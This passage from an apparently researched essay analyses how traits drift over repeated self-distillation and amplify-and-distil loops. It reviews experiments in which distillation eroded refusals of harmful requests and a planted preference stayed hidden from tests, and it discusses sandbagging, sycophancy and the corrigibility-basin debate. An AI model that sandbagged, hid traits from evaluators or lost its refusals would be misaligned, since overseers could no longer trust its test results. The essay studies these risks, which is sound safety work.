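| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, self-distillation | Carried over | Yes, by harmless added text | Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply |
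| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, original model kept as teacher | Carried over | Yes, but towards a fixed target | No rise |

The obvious explanation is that a trait grows only when each round adds a push and the next round builds on the result. Suppose that *d* measures how far a model is from the original on some trait, and that the push moves the teacher's behaviour a further distance *c*. The student closes a share *λ* of the gap between its own starting point and the behaviour it imitates. With a fresh restart, the student begins at zero, so

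$$d_{n+1}=\lambda\,(d_n+c)$$

With carried-over weights, it begins where the previous model ended, so

$$d_{n+1}=d_n+\lambda c$$

If each student closes 90 per cent of the gap, the two equations give:

| | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trait of size 10 at the start, no push, fresh restart | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Trait of size 10 at the start, no push, carried over | 10 | 10 |
| No trait at the start, push of 1, fresh restart | 5.9 | 9.0 |
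| No trait at the start, push of 1, carried over | 9 | 45 |

Without a push, the trait stays the same when weights are carried over, because a model that imitates its own output has on average nothing to learn. With a push, the trait can grow indefinitely in this simple calculation if weights are carried over, but only up to a limit if each model restarts. If the original model remains the teacher, the target stays at 1, and the student's trait approaches that value and stops changing.

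Preference training adds a push that gets stronger as the model moves away from the original. Suppose the push is always a fifth of *d*, the model's distance from the original, and each student closes 70 per cent of the gap between its starting point and its target. The trait then gets 14 per cent stronger each round if each student starts from the previous model's weights, and 16 per cent weaker if each restarts from the original's.

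The controls mostly support this account. When Roe and colleagues restarted preference training from the original model each round, superstitious optimism and cynicism did not grow under their main settings. Optimism grew somewhat when they used much more data and kept the learning rate high, which should bring each student closer to its target, but it stopped growing after the second round. When they carried weights over between rounds of supervised training, continuous training on documents produced no growth, and hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats, about as many as the 20 with restarts.

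In the control by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the weights carried over and the harmless phrase was present throughout, but the teacher remained the original model, and compliance did not rise. Plain training on the original model's safe answers didn't raise it either, so the danger came from letting the teacher change along with the student.

Hopelessness doesn't fit this account, since it grew repeatedly even with fresh restarts and no deliberate push. The lineages that ended in repeated apologies may have become stuck in repetitive text, because small training sets can make a repeated phrase more common with each generation. The account also doesn't explain why self-distillation made models more compliant, since the harmless phrase did not have that effect on the first teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the model's probabilities changed most in the first few words of an answer,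 where earlier work had found that safety training has most of its effect. They suggest that small changes there add up until the model no longer begins with a refusal. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

A fresh restart also protects less than the table might suggest, because it limits growth only through each student falling short of its target. If students closed 99 per cent of the gap to that target instead of 90, a push of 1 each round would move the lineage by 39 after fifty rounds even with restarts, against 49.5 with carried-over weights. Better imitation preserves both the traits that people want and whatever each round adds.

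### Theories of many generations

In *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) model what happens to refusals over repeated distillation. Each request is either ordinary or hazardous, and the system either answers or refuses. They solve the model for students that all start in the same state and for students that start as copies of their teacher.

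When the students share a starting state, the lineage settles at a single level that doesn't depend on the first teacher. If a student would refuse 80 per cent of hazardous requests before distillation, its odds of refusing are 4 to 1. As the pressure to agree with the teacher increases, the lineage's long-run odds rise towards the square of those odds, 16 to 1, or a 94 per cent refusal rate. Stronger pressure also makes the lineage take longer to settle. Convergence to the prior works in a similar way, in that the student determines the end point and the bottleneck determines the speed.

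When each student begins as a copy of its teacher, the theoretical model predicts that refusal rates will move to an extreme. If the first AI refuses 60 per cent of hazardous requests, its descendants end up refusing all of them, and if it refuses 40 per cent, they end up refusing none. This happens because the theoretical model adds the teacher's influence to a tendency the student already has, in effect counting the same tendency twice. Ordinary imitation doesn't involve this double counting, and Roe and colleagues saw no general move to extremes when students inherited their teachers' weights under supervised training.

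Qwen3 14B initially refused about 69 per cent of the unsafe requests, so by this reasoning it should have become safer under self-distillation, but it became less safe. Yi and colleagues' model doesn't include any added text, so the experiment doesn't refute it. The experiment does show that a model's initial refusal rate isn't enough to predict whether its lineage will become safer.

An earlier version of the theory, in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026), covers students that are smaller than their teachers. It predicts that the ability to tell hazardous requests from ordinary ones can disappear, settle at a stable level, or survive only if the first teacher was good enough at it. Both versions agree reasonably well with existing data on how single models trade helpfulness against refusal, but nobody has yet tested their predictions over many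 generations.

Selection can supply the repeated push too. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, model a cycle in which a company picks the outputs it wants its model to learn from, the public then shares the outputs it likes, and those enter the next round's data. If the company chooses from a large pool, the probability of an output *x* with appeal *r*(*x*) changes by

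$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\sum_z p_t(z)\,e^{r(z)}}$$

Each round of selection multiplies the odds of a favoured output by the same factor. If one output in ten has a trait, and selection raises its odds by 10 per cent each round, 93 per cent of outputs will have it after fifty rounds. This calculation assumes that each generation learns the selected outputs perfectly, so the trait would spread this way even if each generation started fresh.

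Falahati and colleagues show that if the company's and the public's favourites overlap, the outputs eventually narrow to what both like best. If they don't overlap, the company's favourites prevail and the public only chooses among them. They also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this kind can at once preserve what only one side likes best, give both sides equal influence and reach the same result from every starting point. Their experiment with GPT-2 tracked only response length, a much simpler property than honesty or caution. When both sides preferred four-word responses, the outputs reached that length within ten rounds.

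### Variables that nobody has separated

Even within Roe and colleagues' preference training, the runs with fresh restarts and those with carried-over weights differed in more than their starting weights. The method penalises a model for moving too far from a reference model, which was always the original model in the restart runs but the previous generation in the carried-over runs. Carrying the weights over while keeping the original as the reference would show how much of the growth came from the moving reference. Carried-over weights also accumulate training from every round, so a model in its tenth round has had about ten times as much training as one trained from a fresh restart.

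Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test fresh restarts, which would mean training an untouched copy of the model on the latest teacher's answers, with the harmless phrase in the teacher's context each time. By the simple equations above, compliance would still rise if the copy imitated its teacher closely enough. Vo and colleagues did not carry weights over from one generation to the next, though they suggest doing so with preference training.

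The experiments also differed in how they updated the network, the size of each round, the form of the training data and how they measured the trait. Self-distillation adjusted every parameter, while the lineages with planted traits and owl preferences used low-rank training. The gap between the 21 per cent owl result and the 97 per cent compliance result therefore does not isolate the effect of carried-over weights.

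Whether a change counts as growth or fading depends on which trait one measures. Researchers added the owl preference to a finished model, and it faded over the generations. Developers also add refusal, through safety training after a model has learned to predict text. The rise in compliance could therefore mean that refusal is fading and the model is returning to habits that safety training had covered up, or that something new is growing. Comparing the changed models with versions from before safety training would help to distinguish these explanations, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared them only with the finished models.

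## How does distilling an amplified system differ from the chains that have been studied?

In most of the chains that have been studied, the best a student could do was match its teacher. An amplify-and-distil loop is meant to make each model more capable than the last. Some of the differences between the loop and these chains should slow drift, while others should speed it up or change its direction. Most of the evidence comes from single rounds of distillation, so we know more about how one link behaves than about where a long chain would end.

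### A teacher with extra help

The teacher in a plain chain has only what it learned as a student, but in the amplification loop the teacher is the previous learner with more time, copies or tools. Even a student that inherits that learner's weights therefore has something new to learn in every round. Under the simple equations for carried-over weights, repeated amplification can keep changing a lineage for as long as the rounds continue. Which traits change depends on how amplification alters the teacher's outputs.

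Ideally, the student learns only skill from the amplified system. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes something close to a single round of amplification and distillation. The teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes a solution that agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. Distillation from this teacher raised scores by 10.5 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary training on the same solutions. The model hardly changed when a placeholder without content replaced the solution, so the gain came from the solution's content.

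But extra help also changes how a teacher writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 mathematics problems, with and without the full solution in its prompt. Without it, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 182 times per answer. With it, the model used them 9 times. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested both copies on four sets of problems:

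| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Trained on unaided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Trained on answers written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The teacher's confidence was justified because it had the solution. The student learned the same confidence without having the solution, and stopped checking its own work. An amplified system could pass on the same fault, since its verdict may leave out doubts that its helpers have settled, while the student has to reach that verdict alone. But a full solution is an extreme form of help. When the model saw only the short final part of the solution, it still used about 160 expressions of doubt per answer.

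Students also seem to copy a teacher's way of reasoning more than its success. Much of the evidence for this comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher then rates every word of it. If the student gave a word *y* the probability *p(y)* and the teacher gives it *q(y)*, the training signal is

$$\log q(y)-\log p(y)$$

On-policy distillation makes a word in the student's output more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and used its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost nearly everything it had gained. When the teacher was instead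 a larger model from the same family, the student fell to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether a teacher has to be right for a student to learn from it. They compared a teacher that had undergone extra reinforcement learning with a larger one that had not, on 7,000 problems that both had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. The student gained 4.4 points from the first teacher on the solved problems and 6.1 on the failed ones, but nothing from the larger teacher on either set. Each teacher had only one attempt at a problem, so it could probably have solved some of the failed ones on another try. Still, the student was clearly learning something other than answers. Yang and colleagues argue that part of it is where to be uncertain, meaning the points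 at which a solution could still go several ways. Giving one teacher another's pattern of uncertainty, without changing its preferred words, was enough to improve the student.

Amplification therefore changes the direction of drift. Repeated amplification and distillation can pass on better reasoning even when some of the conclusions are wrong, but it can also pass on habits that make sense only for a system that has the extra help amplification provides.

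### Successors that differ from their predecessors

*When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) points out that a chain reveals its learners' prior only when they all share it. Developers change their models' size, data and training methods between generations, so a lineage of models may have no fixed end point.

When new learners have different biases from earlier ones, the chain moves towards the new biases over several generations. If the two-hypothesis chain, with one observation per learner, has settled at its learners' prior of 20 per cent B, and all later learners have a prior of 50 per cent, the share of B rises to 31 per cent in the next generation, then to 38 and 42, and gradually approaches 50.

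Successors larger than their teachers may also avoid some of the teachers' errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on the answers of smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The students copied some of the teachers' errors, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though both were trained in the same way to imitate the teachers.

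They also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains a larger one still. With two intermediate models, this worked better on chess puzzles than a single large step, especially for the biggest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting which of two answers people would prefer. The preference result matters most for the loop, because people would need the loop for questions where only human judgement defines a good answer.

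Later results for chess are also modest. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) built a chain that started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and ended with one of 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 39.1 per cent of puzzles when trained through the chain, compared with 38.1 per cent when it learned directly from the smallest model.

When a larger student disagrees with its teacher about a chess move, the student is often right. But if they disagree about how much risk a transit system should accept, the student may have corrected a mistake or lost one of the teacher's preferences, and we can't tell which from the training data. So larger successors should inherit fewer factual errors, but they may also be more likely to replace a teacher's unusual judgement with their own.

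Differences in training can also hinder transfer. Li and colleagues gave one student two teachers with broadly similar scores. The student learned more from the teacher whose reasoning more closely resembled its own, and the gap persisted even after the student's word choices came to overlap about equally with each teacher's.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Learning from a single predecessor probably speeds up change in the laboratory. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which people learned two interchangeable plural markers. By chance, the first learner used one marker slightly more often with some nouns, and the next learner exaggerated the pattern. Over the chain, these chance preferences became strict rules. Learners who had heard several people might have noticed that the preferences differed from person to person.

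Developers rarely train a model on its predecessor's output alone. They add human writing and human ratings, and let models run programs whose results don't depend on the previous generation. In their version, Christiano and colleagues also add new records of the human's decisions throughout training. Even a small share of outside data can prevent collapse, and a larger share can keep a chain close to the original.

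However, some of this evidence partly depends on the model. The human *H* composes answers from the model's replies, so any mistake *H* misses ends up in the human records too. Tests and tools cover only questions with checkable answers.

Outside data can also be biased. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that mixing a model's earlier training with a weaker model's labels does not in general lead to the right answer, because both sources are biased. If the earlier training favours accepting a 6 per cent risk, the weaker model's labels favour 4, and people want 3, no weighted average of 6 and 4 gives 3. Adding more of the same data doesn't help, and the mixture can keep a lineage stable at the wrong value.

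### Large training sets with gaps

A modern model's training set can contain far more examples than any person in a chain saw, and the teacher's probabilities carry more information than its words alone. According to the theory for sampling learners, such a wide bottleneck should make drift slow. But the bottleneck is wide only for situations the training set covers. If a situation comes up once in a million requests, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The student's behaviour in a missed situation depends on how it generalises, just as people in the language experiment had to guess the names of pictures they had never seen.

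Kim and colleagues also used on-policy distillation, with a teacher that had the full solution in its prompt. The student's score fell by about 40 per cent on a competition outside the training, whereas reinforcement learning on the same training problems raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent. They found that suppressing doubt allowed quick progress on a narrow range of tasks but did more harm as the range widened. A developer who tested only on familiar problems could miss the damage.

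On-policy distillation fills some gaps, because the teacher responds to mistakes the student makes. But the teacher's guidance on those mistakes may be poor. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher with extra context became much less accurate when it continued the student's flawed text, and that deliberately corrupting the text had a similar effect. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) checked whether teachers favoured a student's final answer when it was right and disfavoured it when it was wrong. A teacher with 4 billion parameters got this the wrong way round 31 per cent of the time, and one with 235 billion did so 51 per cent of the time. The largest teacher disfavoured nearly everything the student wrote, right or wrong.

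For rare situations, then, the loop resembles a chain with a very narrow bottleneck, and the students' biases should matter most there.

### Students trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps that reduce its training error. The result may not match what a Bayesian learner would conclude, and the student may not even behave like its teacher.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on the easiest version of the task, copying a network of the same design. After 300 passes through the data, a student agreed with its teacher on 79 per cent of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83 per cent. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training didn't find them. When the researchers started the student from a mixture of random weights and the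 teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100 per cent once the teacher's share of the mixture was 37.5 per cent, but stayed low when that share was 25 per cent. Starting the student from the teacher's own starting weights made no difference to agreement.

This helps to explain why carried-over weights preserve a trait so well when nothing pushes the trait to change. Imitation is harder in the amplification loop, because a student that starts with the previous model's weights has to imitate that model plus its help, and there may be no nearby weights that do so. The closest comparison in Stanton and colleagues' experiments is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Even with their best method, the student disagreed with an ensemble of five on 14 per cent of new images. These were small image classifiers that mostly started from random weights, so the figures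 may not apply to language models.

Language models also learn some things from a teacher far more easily than others. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated skills from facts using random tables of digits, which a model can only memorise. All students knew 20 tables and could apply them in sequence. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could also do calculations with branches. Students of the teacher that could handle branches solved 79 per cent of branching calculations of a kind they had never seen, while students of the teacher that knew more tables correctly answered only 13 per cent of single questions about the new tables.

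The reason lies in how on-policy distillation usually measures disagreement. The formula given earlier for context distillation averages over the teacher's probabilities (forward KL), whereas on-policy methods mostly average over the student's (reverse KL). For a possible next word *a*, the two methods change the student's score in proportion to

$$\text{forward: } q(a)-p(a)\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(a)\left[\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

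The second expression rearranges one from *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the teacher gives the right word a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and both divide the rest among other words in the same proportions. The forward push is 0.989 and the reverse push only 0.011, because *p(a)* multiplies everything in the reverse formula. In the reverse case, the student's existing probabilities therefore act much like a prior, and the student barely learns an answer to which it gives almost no probability.

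Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11 to 54 per cent in one model and from 33 to 94 per cent in another. Forward KL may also explain why Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) succeeded in teaching a model new facts in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their model reached 89 per cent accuracy with a teacher that had both an article and a worked answer in its prompt, and a survey by Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, lists their method as using forward KL. A developer's choice of formula can therefore affect how much of an amplified system's knowledge reaches its successor.

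Some of the improvement may not come from imitation. When Ding and Zhang replaced the teacher's signals with a fixed penalty on the fifth of words that the student had rated least likely, the student improved about as much as with a real teacher. If this is right, part of each round's change comes from reinforcing what the student already favoured, and more rounds would strengthen its biases. But this can't explain all of the improvement. In Tang and Yang's experiment, students learned branching calculations only from teachers that could do them, and Li and colleagues' student got worse when it learned from a worse teacher. The penalty probably works best when the student can already solve a problem and mainly needs to stop making unlikely choices.

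The teacher in the loop also changes as the student does. In 1,200 training runs, Zuin and colleagues varied how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's. A teacher that followed slowly improved learning on the new task, but one that followed too quickly made it worse, and the best speed depended on the task and the model. A teacher that follows its student picks up the student's mistakes as well as its progress. In the experiment with majority solutions, a teacher that always shared the student's current weights caused training to collapse within a few steps. The measured disagreement fell to zero while the model's outputs lost all variety, so close agreement between teacher and student doesn't prove that a round has gone well.

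### Successors that developers reject

The basic theory of chains has no selection, but developers can discard bad training examples and reject bad successors. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess chain shows how much this can help. They trained a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's move was correct, and kept only the moves it rated highest. The results for the 14-billion-parameter student were:

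| How the student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through the chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, with the filter | 44.1% |
| Through the chain, with the filter | 48.2% |
| From the puzzle collection's own answers | 40.0% |

The chain added 1 point without the filter and 4 points with it. Surprisingly, the filtered students beat one trained on the official answers. The choice of puzzles mattered more than better moves, which explain little of this result. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but restored the official answers, the directly trained student still solved 43.6 per cent.

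The filter needed puzzles with known answers, and such filters became less reliable when the researchers applied them to a different kind of task. It also unintentionally selected for easier puzzles. That was harmless here and perhaps even useful, but it shows that selecting for one property can also select for another.

Kim and colleagues' results show a more serious limit. Every answer in their harmful training set was correct, so a correctness filter would have kept them all. Testing the finished model on unseen problems would have revealed the damage, but only because those problems have known answers.

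Suppose developers train four candidates in each round, keep the one with the best test score, and build the next round on it. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, selection raises the score by about one standard deviation per round. An untested trait whose correlation with the score is −0.2 would fall by about a fifth of a standard deviation per round, or about two standard deviations over ten rounds. If the correlation were zero, the trait would drift as it would without selection.

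### How relevant the chain evidence remains

Two features of the loop make the chain evidence more relevant. Training sets leave many situations uncovered, and gradient descent lets the student's existing tendencies influence what it learns. The other four make it less relevant, at least for what developers can check:

| Chain results assume | In the loop | Likely effect on drift | Relevance of chain evidence |
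|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow bottleneck | Plenty of data for common situations, little or none for rare ones | Slow in common situations, stronger in rare ones | Higher for rare situations |
| Bayesian learners | Gradient descent, which copies imperfectly and favours what the student already does | Often stronger, but hard to calculate | Higher for the direction of drift, lower for exact end points |
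| A teacher that is only the last learner | The last learner with extra help | Redirected by whatever the help changes | Lower |
| Learners with the same bias | Successors of different sizes and training | Redirected toward the newest models' biases | Lower |
| No evidence from outside | Human data, tests and tools | Weaker where they apply | Lower for checkable traits |
| No selection | Rejection of bad data and models | Weaker for measured traits, possibly redirected for others | Lower for measured traits |

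The last two rows depend more on the trait than on the loop. Every round will include tests that can expose a coding habit that makes programs fail, but for a judgement that no test covers, the loop remains much closer to a chain without outside evidence or selection.

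## What should be expected to drift in repeated amplification and distillation?

A judgement that no test covers changes twice in every round of the loop. Amplification changes it because a model with extra help behaves differently from the same model alone. Distillation then moves it partway toward the successor's own bias. A simple calculation illustrates how the two changes combine over many rounds, using made-up numbers because nobody has measured them for a real loop.

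### A push and a pull

Let *x* be the share of doubtful cases in which a model admits that it is unsure. Amplification changes this share by *a*, the push. Distillation then moves the result a fraction *λ* of the way toward *p*, the share that the successor's own bias favours:

$$x_{\text{next}}=(1-\lambda)(x+a)+\lambda p$$

(Here *λ* is the share lost at each hand-over. In the equations for planted traits, the same letter stood for the share that a student picked up.) The lineage comes to rest where another round leaves *x* unchanged:

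$$x^{*}=p+\frac{a(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1. With no push, the lineage settles at 0.2, and its distance from 0.2 halves about every seven generations. If amplification adds 0.05 each round, perhaps because one of the helpers looks for gaps in the evidence, the lineage settles at 0.65. A push of 5 percentage points per round raises the final level by 45 points because each round keeps nine-tenths of what earlier rounds added.

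The same multiplication applies to a push that nobody wants. Kim and colleagues' teacher expressed far less doubt when it could see the solution, and an amplified system may do likewise once its helpers have settled the difficult points. If the first model admits doubt in 80 per cent of doubtful cases, its successors do so as follows:

| Push from amplification each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
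|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 79% | 74% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| None | 74% | 55% | 41% | 27% | 20% |
| −1 point | 73% | 52% | 35% | 19% | 11% |
| −5 points | 70% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, the formula gives an impossible resting point of −25 per cent. Instead, the amplified system stops expressing doubt altogether, and the successor's bias brings the rate back up to 2 per cent at each hand-over.

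Keeping the original 80 per cent would require a push of 6.7 points every round. Developers would also need to know *λ* quite accurately, because if each hand-over lost 15 per cent instead of 10, the same push would maintain only 58 per cent. Better imitation slows the loss but increases the effect of small pushes. With *λ* at 0.02, a push of one point every round moves the resting point from 20 to 69 per cent.

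### Where a linear model misleads

The equation assumes that every hand-over loses the same fraction, but the best data on a long lineage contradict this. In the owl lineages, Vo and colleagues found that the internal measure kept an average of 95.5 per cent of its value at each step from the first generation to the fifth, and 98.5 per cent from the fifth to the tenth. A curve proportional to *k*<sup>−0.11</sup>, where *k* is the generation, described the decline closely. When they fitted it to the first seven generations, it predicted the next three to within 0.002.

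If that curve continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45 per cent of the first model's value. At the earlier rate of loss, it would have less than 1 per cent. Ten generations provide little evidence for a forecast of a hundred, though. One possible reason for the slowdown is that a trait has several parts, and students copy some much better than others. The parts they copy badly would disappear early, leaving the rest.

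Assuming a constant push can be just as misleading, because in Roe and colleagues' preference training the push grew as the model moved away from the original. Suppose amplification adds a fraction *g* of the model's current distance from *p*. Each round then multiplies that distance by (1 − *λ*)(1 + *g*), so the trait keeps growing without settling if *g* is above *λ*/(1 − *λ*). With *λ* at 0.1, the threshold is about 11 per cent. The trait fades slowly with a push of 10 per cent and grows slowly with one of 12 per cent, and a developer could hardly tell the two apart over a few rounds.

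The equation also allows only one resting point, as does the straight line that Perez and colleagues fitted to their chains of texts, although some of those chains ended in two clusters. It leaves out chance, treats each property separately, and keeps *p* fixed across generations. The predictions below use it only to work out the direction and rough size of drift.

### Unchecked properties and rare behaviour

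A property should drift toward the successor's bias if neither outside evidence nor a test bears on it. The evidence for this is strong in people, whose chains reached a rising line from almost any starting curve. It is moderate in language models, where Guo and colleagues' retrained models became similar even though one group started from ordinary text and the other from an artificial corpus. We can predict where a lineage will end up with much less confidence, because the successor's bias is hard to measure separately.

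In the linear model, the gap between two lineages shrinks by a fraction *λ* each round, whatever the values of *p* and *a*, as long as both lineages receive the same push. With *λ* at 0.1, lineages that started at 20 and 80 per cent would be about 2.5 points apart after 30 rounds. If they were still nearly 60 points apart, that would be evidence that distillation was exerting almost no pull.

Rare behaviour should disappear before common behaviour, because each successor is trained on fewer examples of it and has to infer more. If a common habit shrinks by 1 per cent per round and a rare one by 30 per cent, then after ten rounds about 90 per cent of the common habit remains but only about 3 per cent of the rare one. In Guo and colleagues' lineages, rare constructions and rare irregular verbs did disappear first.

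Behaviour that depends on context should be fragile for the same reason. Vo and colleagues used a system prompt throughout their models' training. When it was removed, the first models still mentioned owls in 75 to 87 per cent of replies, but the students never did, even in the first generation. With a prompt that identified them as ChatGPT, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in only 3 of 180 replies.

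This prediction is well supported for grammar but has little direct support for the behaviour that matters most to safety, since none of the lineage experiments compared refusals of rare and common requests. An exception is that a rare response can survive if it follows from a rule the model uses all the time, as the regular past tense of a rare verb does. A model that refuses an unusual dangerous request because it understands the danger may therefore pass on that refusal better than one that has learned a list of forbidden topics. The prediction would be wrong if a lineage kept its rare, irregular habits as reliably as its common ones, even when the training data hardly covered the rare ones.

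### The first hand-over

The first hand-over may lose more than any later one, as it did in the owl lineages and in several chains of rewritten text. But Vo and colleagues point out that the first step in their lineages was also the only one that changed the kind of training data. In two further tests, they gave the first model more adjustable parameters. These models still preferred owls, but they wrote about them in most of their number sequences, and the filter kept only 15 and 6 per cent of the material. Their students mentioned owls in 1.7 and 0 per cent of replies. So a first hand-over can lose nearly everything for reasons that have little to do with the student's bias.

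Every round of the amplification loop involves a change of this kind. The successor has to give in one step a verdict that took the previous model and its helpers many steps, so a loss that happened once in the owl lineages might recur in every round. Some changes also start late. Guo and colleagues' text became more systematic for three generations and then less so. The prediction is therefore weak, and a lineage that lost the same proportion at every hand-over, or more at later ones, would count against it.

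### A push that repeats

A trait can grow if every round pushes it in the same direction, even if the push is too small to notice. Of the predictions about safety, this one has the best experimental support, though only for some kinds of training. Roe and colleagues attribute the growth in their preference training to a "compounding pressure" of this kind.

Whether repeated self-distillation makes a model unsafe depends on the added text, but the text's meaning is a poor guide to its effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested harmless phrases such as "Excellent" and "I like Owls", and the latter raised Phi-4's compliance with unsafe requests to as much as 89 per cent. When they used "Do not help with my request" instead, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

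Rejecting incoherent models might not stop such growth. The highly compliant models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported each gave broken answers at most 5 per cent of the time. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew, so they were not simply settling on one stock reply.

Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for growth, because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers. They also mention that sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, could grow if training rewards cautious responses. They list excessive hedging among the traits that human raters may favour. Admissions of doubt could therefore become more common if raters encourage them, or less common if confident helpers suppress them.

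The prediction is conditional. Starting each student afresh limits how far drift can grow if students copy imperfectly, and outside evidence can oppose the push. It would count against the prediction if a lineage with carried-over weights were measurably pushed in the same direction every round, with nothing opposing the push, and still didn't drift. Whether ordinary improvement provides such a push is harder to answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether repeated self-distillation on coding tasks would make a model less safe as its coding improves, but they haven't tested it.

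### What tests will miss

Testing after a single round can give a misleading picture of where a lineage will end up. In the table above, the four lineages are within 9 points of one another after one round but end up as much as 63 points apart. A test with 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so after one round it could easily fail to distinguish a lineage that will settle at 65 per cent from one that will settle at 20.

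Perez and colleagues found that a text's difficulty could barely change in one rewrite but change greatly over a chain of them. In the self-distillation experiments, testing the harmless phrases on the original models would have shown no sign of the later drift.

It is well established that early tests can mislead, but how often they do depends on the task. In Perez and colleagues' chains, later texts differed from the first rewrite less often when the instruction was to rephrase than when it allowed more freedom. Perez and colleagues could also predict the fiftieth step fairly well from the first ten, so several rounds of testing are much better than one. If models reliably ranked in the same order after one round as after many, across a wide range of traits, the prediction that early tests mislead would be wrong.

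A trait can also stop showing up in tests while remaining inside the model, as the owl preference apparently did under an empty prompt. In the lineage where Vo and colleagues found that the preference had not been passed on, the internal measure was zero under the empty prompt, though not under the usual one. This makes it more likely that the positive readings in the other lineages reflected something related to owls.

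The evidence is narrow because it covers only one harmless preference in one small model trained by one method. Independent raters agreed almost completely with the count of owl mentions, but they checked only 15 replies given under the empty prompt, so the count could have missed up to about a fifth of mentions there. Vo and colleagues also did not continue a lineage from a model that no longer showed the preference in any tested context, so they did not test whether such a model can still pass the preference on.

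To find the hidden preference, the researchers needed the first models, which they had trained to have it. Directions built without those models became less reliable by the tenth generation, and even building these required knowing that the trait involved owls. A developer looking for an unknown fault would have neither the original models nor a known trait to look for. The prediction would matter much less if later work found that such internal traces were too weak to affect behaviour in any realistic context.

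### The argument for a basin of corrigibility

In 2017 Christiano argued that it could be enough for the loop to preserve corrigibility, even if it didn't copy every value exactly. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction, and Christiano used the term broadly to include helping people find and fix the system's faults.

If a model has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseers want and only acts on that idea, it will tend to build successors with the same error, and further errors can accumulate. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's argument that even a model with only approximate knowledge of its overseers' preferences would know that they "would prefer the approximation get better rather than worse". A corrigible model would therefore help to build successors that are closer to what its overseers want.

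Christiano concluded that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a model that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more corrigible. Developers would therefore have some room for error. Amplification might distort a system's values, but the system would keep working to correct the distortion unless it was large enough to destroy corrigibility itself. Christiano described the argument as informal and accepted that corrigibility learned from examples could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

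Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2018 that neither amplification nor distillation necessarily preserves such a property. Amplification combines many helpers, and the combination may lack a good quality that every helper has. If a thousand decent people each carry out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their decency doesn't affect what the calculation is for.

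The objection to distillation bears more directly on transmission chains. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and thought this a valuable idea. But real imitations are inexact, and how much trustworthiness they lose depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent but otherwise identical would probably be safe, whereas one that people merely couldn't tell from him would offer no assurance about anything they can't detect. The loop also needs imitations of systems made of earlier imitations, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that goodness would survive both steps.

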